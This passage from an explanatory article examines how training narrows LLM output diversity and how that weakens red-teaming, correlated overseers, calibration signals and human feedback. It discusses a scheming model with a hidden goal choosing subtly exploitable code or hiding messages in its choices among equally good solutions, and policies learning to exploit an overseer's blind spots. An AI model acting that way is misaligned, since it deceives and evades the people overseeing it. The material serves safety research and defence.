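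For each design, Gupta and colleagues estimated the probability that its best result from five runs would beat the baseline's on at least seven of the twelve combinations. The probability was lowest, at 0.033, for the full OpenEvolve-style design. It was highest, at 0.914, for a design that usually modifies the best program but 20% of the time modifies one picked from the whole history. After correcting for the number of designs tested, they could not rule out chance as the explanation for even this advantage.

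Islands and grids may still be useful despite this result. Gupta and colleagues added the grid together with a change to the prompt, so they could not separate the two effects. Each run also generated only 160 to 1,600 programs, whereas FunSearch used about a million samples. Five islands that share 160 programs get 32 each, which may be too few for an unusual approach to develop on any island. The comparison was also based only on the best score, and a tester who wants many different faults could still prefer a grid that produces a slightly worse best candidate.

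Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reached a similar conclusion with a budget of $20 per problem. Their simple method generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for more. It matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems, although they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The formulation of the problem mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, existing systems had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, while a better formulation allowed every method they tested to reach 0.3482.

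Smaller ablations suggest that the details of island design matter. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), two fixed islands did better than five at packing circles into a square, while five averaged higher in signal processing, though results varied widely between runs. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reports that exchanging programs at fixed intervals wasted effort while islands were still improving on their own. It also found that exchange between randomly chosen islands did even worse, because it introduced programs that did not fit the receiving group. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) achieved substantial gains with a simpler measure, rejecting new programs that nearly duplicated old ones.

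### One model that samples in proportion to reward

A generative flow network aims for similar variety without storing a population. It builds an output step by step, and training makes the probability of each finished output proportional to its reward, which must be positive. A text written from left to right can arise in only one way, so the condition is simply

Z π(y) = R(y),

where Z is the sum of all rewards, which the network has to estimate. A common training loss is the squared error of this equation in logarithms:

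[log Z + log π(y) − log R(y)]².

In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, so Z is 2.9. With starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the quantity in brackets is 0.37 for A, 0.25 for B and −1.24 for C. Training therefore makes A and B less likely and C more likely, even though A and C earn the same reward. Ordinary reward maximisation doesn't make this correction. The loss reaches zero when the probabilities of A, B and C are 34%, 31% and 34%, the same target as inverse probability scaling. The loss also works on stored outputs, so a developer can keep training on C after the policy has stopped producing it.

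The method does not use cells, so its compute does not grow with their number. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* mentions related work that trains a policy to sample diverse attacks. However, a generative flow network, like MARA, balances individual texts rather than modes. Nonsense texts can also outweigh the good ones because there are more of them, as with an entropy bonus alone.

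Developers can reduce the nonsense by multiplying the reward by the text's probability under the reference model. If they use π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) as the reward, the target distribution is the same as the optimum under a KL penalty, so it is just as concentrated when β is small. Training with the new loss may reach that target more reliably, but it can't make the target broader.

### Several reward models

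A population can also consist of scorers. A developer who doubts one reward model can train several and average their scores. As with agents that vote, the benefit depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the error of a five-model average has a standard deviation of 0.45 when the errors are independent and 0.77 when their correlation is 0.5. Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share. Five models trained on the same raters' judgments may all overrate long answers, in which case their average will too.

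Using the lowest score is safer when only one model misses a fault, but it can make the policy narrower. Suppose five models score an unusual but good answer at 0.3, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7, and a familiar answer between 0.75 and 0.85. The unusual answer has the higher average (1.0 against about 0.8) but the lower minimum (0.3 against 0.75). If the models' scores differ most on outputs unlike their training data, using the minimum penalises rare modes whether they are good or bad.

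Specialist models trained on different data should share fewer errors, because a gap in one training set might not appear in the others. But each specialist has less data to learn from, and specialists that start from the same base model can still share its weaknesses. As in mixed debate teams, weaker members can also lower accuracy by more than their variety raises it.

### Teams of research agents

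AI agents that do research in parallel are a population whose members can read one another's results. Two studies from Anthropic and its fellows programme tested whether giving the agents different starting directions keeps such teams varied, and the two results conflict.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave two teams of nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The agents shared findings and code. Each agent in one team had its own broad research direction, while those in the other had none. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, while the other team's approaches stayed varied, and it improved faster and achieved a better final result.

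Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found that starting a team with different ideas made its proposals more varied only at first. Teams of five agents looked for ways to train a small model to resist jailbreaks. Some teams started with five different ideas from human researchers, some with one shared idea and some with none. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured variety as the entropy of the families over eleven consecutive proposals. At the start, teams given five ideas had an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families, compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams given one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

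The type of guidance may explain the disagreement. Wen and colleagues used deliberately vague directions. In preliminary tests, specific ideas that Claude had written in advance led to much worse results. Chen and colleagues supplied complete methods and told agents that they could abandon theirs if another clearly worked better. The later study has stronger evidence for its own task because it used seven teams of each kind, while the earlier study used one of each. But the tasks, agent models and diversity measures also differed, so neither result establishes what would happen in other settings.

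Other work suggests that sharing results leads agents to similar designs. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents initially explored different designs, then converged on the same one as a shared leaderboard favoured it. The entropy of their choices fell from about 2.8 to 0.8, then rose to 3.8 after the prompts required the agents to spend part of their effort on different designs. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) finds that running agents in parallel is not enough to keep their ideas diverse, because ten agents with identical prompts still concentrated on similar ideas.

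Isolation also has a drawback. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) examined eight research runs that started from the same state and did not communicate. Each tended to stay within its own group of similar solutions, and their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. The set of runs remained varied, but the weaker runs kept refining poor approaches because they had no access to the better ones. Chen and colleagues found weak evidence of the same drawback when they removed the shared forum. The best method then closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect safety score instead of 23.3%, but they ran each condition only once, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

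Agents that see one another's work can still diverge if instructed to. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) compared ways of prompting a model for many ideas. The range of ideas grew fastest when prompts included an earlier idea, the model's own or a peer's, and an instruction to produce something different.

Agents should converge if one approach is best. Across the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues studied, teams that explored more broadly did not get better scores. But gains on one benchmark may not carry over to related ones. When one team optimised a single test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. More agents with more varied ideas would still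 have been optimising for the same test.

Chen and colleagues also tried to force novelty by letting agents train only methods that a judge model rated as sufficiently surprising. The resulting methods matched or beat the unrestricted ones on the benchmarks. In separate conversational audits, the novel method for reducing power-seeking was much safer than the unrestricted one, but the novel method for reducing sycophancy was worse than the unrestricted one and barely better than no training.

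## What the loss of diversity costs oversight

Most methods for preserving variety have drawbacks, such as extra computation, a lower success rate or weaker answers. Whether they are worth using depends on what the people and systems that oversee a model lose when variety disappears.

### Faults that tests never reach

Suppose one user request in a hundred triggers a certain fault in a model. If test requests resemble real ones, 1,000 tests will find the fault with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.9%. If the test generator has narrowed so that only one test in 10,000 triggers the fault, the probability falls to 9.5%, even though users still trigger it as often as before.

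A clean report is then much weaker evidence that the fault is absent. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault exists. A thousand clean tests from the varied generator reduce that probability to about 0.004%, while a thousand from the narrowed generator reduce it only to 47.5%.

The Good–Turing estimator (1953) approximates the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure that earlier tests missed. It divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the number of tests, so if 20 kinds appeared once each in 1,000 tests, the chance is about 2%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that appeared in too few tests to show whether a system handles them reliably. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound on the chance of a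 new kind of failure. Developers can check this bound after every test and stop testing once it is low enough.

The bound comes from a series of imaginary bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. In the simplest version, a gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + u after a test that reveals no new kind of failure and by u after a test that does. If the true chance is above u, the bets lose money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. Reaching that sum is strong evidence that the chance is below u. With u at 5%, this takes 62 tests in a row with no new kind of failure. The full method mixes many bet sizes and starting times, because early tests usually reveal many new kinds of failure.

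Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of seeing a new kind of failure was below 10%.

The guarantee holds only if test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, or differ from it by a known and limited factor. A collapsed attacker breaks this condition. If all 900 of its successes exploit the same fault, no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero even if nine other faults remain. Knowing how narrow the tests are helps, but more tests are then needed. If some real requests are 100 times rarer in the tests than in real use, the method of Li and colleagues has to make its bets 100 times smaller, and the simple version above needs about 6,000 clean tests instead of 62.

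Another approach extrapolates from the riskiest test requests to rarer ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to elicit a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. However, one model wrote all the requests for a given substance from the same prompt, and the method assumes that test and real requests come from the same distribution. The experiment therefore shows that the method works for larger numbers of requests from the same generator, but it doesn't test kinds of request that the generator never writes.

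Rare answers to a known request are easier to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered model gives an answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

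The best reply to the worry about missed faults is that developers can include real user requests alongside generated tests. If 100 of the 1,000 tests are real requests, those 100 alone have a 63% chance of finding the fault, and 300 would have a 95% chance. This works well for faults that ordinary users trigger, but poorly for faults that only a skilled attacker would trigger or that depend on situations that have not yet occurred, because records of past use contain few or no examples of them. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, random testing cannot rule out extremely rare but catastrophic failures.

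### Overseers that miss the same faults

Developers often add a second check in case the first one fails. If each check misses a fraction p of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a fault with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Two checks that each miss 10% of faults will both miss 1% of faults if their misses are independent, and 6.4% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.6. In the correlated case, the second check misses 64% of the faults that got past the first.

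Mode collapse can make different models more alike if they already favour the same answers. Suppose two models choose independently among the same three answers, each with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. They agree 46% of the time. If training makes each give its favourite answer 99% of the time, they agree 98% of the time. If their favourites had differed, the same training would have made them disagree almost always. Developers therefore can't infer how correlated the models' errors are from how much variety each model has lost, and have to measure the correlation directly.

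In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
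| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three wrong answers attract 70%, 20% and 10% of all mistakes, two models that err independently will still agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. The reason for the agreement matters little to an overseer, because a mistake that both models make gets through either way. Kim and colleagues also showed that using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the grades of less accurate models, because the grader accepted mistakes it had made itself.

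Errors in the original answer keys could explain part of the trend with accuracy. If a key is wrong, two accurate models will give the same right answer and both be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one, every model chose the same answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Such questions may expose a shared misconception, but they are also the first to check for a faulty key.

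Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connected similarity to two forms of oversight. They first needed a measure that would not rate two models as similar merely because both are usually right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Observed agreement takes into account the probabilities the models give to each option. As a simple example, take two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Independent models would agree on 64% of questions by both being right and on another 1.3% by choosing the same wrong option. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42.

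In the first experiment, nine judge models graded written answers from 39 models to questions in a range of subjects, without an answer key. Judges gave higher grades to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between grade and similarity. More accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 graded 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

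In the second experiment, small models (the supervisors) labelled data for training larger ones (the students). Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students improved more when they differed more from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A different supervisor's labels contain information that the student lacks. The supervisors correctly answered some questions that the students got wrong even when trained on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisors' labels instead got 42% of these questions right.

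Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that κ rose with accuracy. They note that they have shown correlations, not causes, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse. The results also come from multiple-choice tests of models that newer ones have since surpassed.

Different developers' models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. In their main comparison of 25 models, the average embedding similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The low end is no higher than the baseline Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas,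 so shared wording is better evidence of sameness. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". An overseer who asks several companies' models what could go wrong with a plan may therefore get the same list from each.

Models that start with different views can also become more alike when they talk to each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) found that in 98 of 108 runs, agents' opinions varied less after a group discussion than when the same agents worked alone.

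Accuracy can make up for correlation, though. Two checks that each miss 1% of faults together miss about 0.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, while two independent checks that each miss 10% together miss 1%. So a developer should not replace two good overseers with two poor ones just because the poor ones differ from each other. Overseers can also differ in their information instead of their training, for example when one runs code that another only reads.

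The joint-miss formula, however, assumes that faults occur regardless of what the overseers can see. A policy trained on one overseer's verdicts earns reward for the faults that overseer misses, so training can make those faults more common. If only those faults remain, a second overseer whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's catches 36% of them, whereas an independent one would catch 90%.

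### Agreement that no longer signals confidence

When a model gives the same answer to a question many times, people often take the repetition as a sign that the answer is right. This is reasonable if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 60% of the time are right 60% of the time. An overseer can then send the questions that the model answers inconsistently to a person.

Training on reward removes this signal even when every reward is correct. Take questions on which the model favours answer A over answer B by 60% to 40%, and A is right 60% of the time. A policy that answers A with probability q earns an average reward of

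0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, although A is still wrong on 40% of such questions.

Suppose training stops a little short of that and raises the odds of A over B to the tenth power. The model now answers A 98.3% of the time. Its accuracy on a single attempt rises from 52% to almost 60%, so an ordinary benchmark would show an improvement. But if a person reviews every question with less than 90% agreement, that person would have seen all these questions before training and would see hardly any of them now.

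According to Slocum and colleagues, earlier studies found that RLHF and DPO make models highly confident whether or not they are right. When Slocum and colleagues gave entropy a separate, larger weight in training, the model was less overconfident and better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

However, overconfidence need not destroy information. In the example, raising the sampling temperature to 10 would restore the 60–40 split exactly. A developer can work out such a correction using some labelled questions. Slocum and colleagues say that adjusting the temperature works well for single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but not for long ones.

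The correction also requires the model's probabilities, but many overseers see only a few samples. If the model originally preferred A by 70% to 30%, the same training would make it answer A 99.98% of the time. Sixteen samples would then all agree 99.7% of the time, compared with 76% for a question where the original split was 60% to 40%. An overseer who sees only unanimous samples therefore can't tell much about which split the model started with.

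Asking other models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, and with 15 models, some of the answers that only a few got right must have been lucky guesses. Even so, clear majorities for a wrong answer were evidently common.

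### Judgments that only a minority holds

When human raters disagree, the minority has sometimes noticed a problem that the majority missed. Suppose one person in five would recognise that a friendly answer is subtly manipulative. If 25 raters are picked at random, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one will object. A judge model that has learned to give the majority's verdict will approve the answer however many times it is run.

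Replacing raters with such a model also makes the loss harder to repair. In the earlier example of raters split 80% to 20%, a larger entropy weight could restore the 4-to-1 ratio because the reward still contained the original split. If a judge model supplies the labels and sides with the majority 99% of the time, the same correction brings the ratio back only to 99 to 1, because the labels no longer contain the original split.

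The best direct evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and judge models matched human ratings less well on items where people's preferences differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. So models are weaker substitutes for people where a range of human opinion matters most. The study did not test how training on such judgments affects a policy.

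One objection is that much disagreement among raters is noise. Raters get tired, misread answers and click the wrong button, and a judge that follows the majority filters out these errors. Slocum and colleagues accept this about their own training data. Asking the same people again can help separate noise from real differences, because considered views mostly stay the same when careless errors change. But repeating questions is expensive, and so is using many raters. At 25 people per item, the 31,250 judgments cover only 1,250 items. It would be cheaper to use models for routine items and save human raters for items on which a small sample of people disagree. Disagreement among the models is a poor way to find those items if the models have already converged.

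### The case for uniform behaviour

Much of the variety that training removes is error, as the separate measurements for correct answers showed, and is not worth keeping. Predictability also makes a model easier to test. If a model handles a certain kind of request in only one way, a single test shows what it will do. But if it responds in a second, harmful way one time in 1,000, then 1,000 tests have only a 63% chance of revealing it.

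Refusing harmful requests is the clearest case. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each request, they took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| | Most likely answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
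| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge model scored the answers, and with so many samples even a very low rate of false alarms matters. A rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests. But the judge cannot have been that inaccurate on Olmo 3, and if it was equally reliable on all five models, false alarms account for at most 18 percentage points of any figure. Most of these models therefore did not refuse consistently enough. At a million such requests a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer means an average of one harmful answer a day.

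A model that responds uniformly to one wording of a request may not do so for another. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore behave predictably in every test and differently with users, so testers still need varied prompts to check that its behaviour is uniform.

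Uniform behaviour also concentrates the damage when something is wrong. Suppose one of 100 ways of writing a login page has a security hole that nobody knows about. If a model uses all 100 equally, 1% of the sites it builds are vulnerable. If it always uses the same one, there is a 1% chance that an attacker can break into every site.

Kim and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulated hiring, where each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but the others had no firm that would judge them differently.

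### Randomness among equally good solutions

Another argument for variety concerns models that might work against their developers. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post by Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, considers tasks with many acceptable solutions, such as writing code or advising on research. A model with a hidden goal could choose a high-scoring solution that also helps that goal, such as working code that makes a later attack easier. It could also hide messages in its choices. Choosing among 1,024 equally good programs conveys 10 bits, so 100 such tasks convey 1,000. Training does not discourage this, because the reward is the same whichever solution the model chooses.

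A collapsed model may still have this problem. If it always writes the same program, its choice can't be used to send a message, but that program may be the one with the weakness. Pfau and Irving would rather have the model choose at random among the good solutions, so that no hidden goal can influence the choice.

In theory, a generative flow network at its optimum does this, because it samples solutions in proportion to their reward. Pfau and Irving expect that real training would rarely reach the optimum. A model that falls short of the optimum can increase its entropy in ways that don't affect safety, such as by varying variable names.

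They therefore propose a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a rule that marks some outputs as "evil", and Alice then produces a solution. Alice wins if her solution is unmarked. Otherwise, Bob wins if he can produce an unmarked solution that scores about as well. Suppose there are four equally good programs. If Alice always writes the same one, Bob learns to mark it and wins every time. If she picks one at random and Bob marks a single program, he wins only a quarter of the time. Alice's best strategy is to choose each program equally often, even though nobody has said which one is dangerous.

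Limiting Bob's rules to those a short prompt can express could keep the game from rewarding trivial variety. Such a prompt can describe code that relies on an outside library, but not an arbitrary renaming of variables.

The safety argument also assumes that every bad output has a good one close by with a similar score. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs are good if she plays the ideal strategy. Pfau and Irving present this weak guarantee as a starting point.

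A commenter on the post objected that the game could make a good model worse. If a rule can mark insecure code, another can mark secure code, and Bob could use it to punish an Alice who always writes secure code. The reply was that good solutions greatly outnumber bad ones, so an even spread over all of them is mostly good. The commenter answered that this relies on the ideal optimum the game was meant to avoid. The defence in a later reply rested more on smaller aims, such as making it hard for a model to serve the same hidden goal across many tasks.

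The same commenter would prefer to penalise a model for departing from what a careful person would have written next. That would directly discourage strange choices, but it requires a steady supply of work from people capable enough to do the task. Bob and Alice might also cooperate if they share a hidden goal. The post reports no experiments, but the comments suggest training a model to write insecure code, having it play the game, and seeing whether the rate of insecure code returns to normal.

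### Variety in the tools and in the deployed model

A model can refuse consistently and still choose at random among good solutions, because the randomness applies only to outputs that are already acceptable. Much of the apparent conflict over diversity disappears when people specify which model they mean and what should vary in it.

| | What should vary | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
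| Attackers and test generators | Topics, situations and kinds of attack | The definition of a failure |
| Overseers and judges | Training, information and methods, so that they miss different faults | The standard they apply |
| Feedback on contested questions | The judgments, in line with real differences between people | The facts |
| Deployed model, harmful requests | At most the wording of the refusal | The refusal |
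| Deployed model, open tasks | The choice among equally good solutions | The quality of the result |

Developers often build the tools from the same assistant they deploy, so training that makes the assistant predictable can narrow the tools as well. Using a separate version avoids this. Jones and colleagues generated their attack requests with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful, and Angell and colleagues altered a copy of each model to find its rare harmful answers. Neither step changed the model being tested. Such versions would be dangerous if misused, so developers who keep them for testing have to guard them more closely than the assistant.
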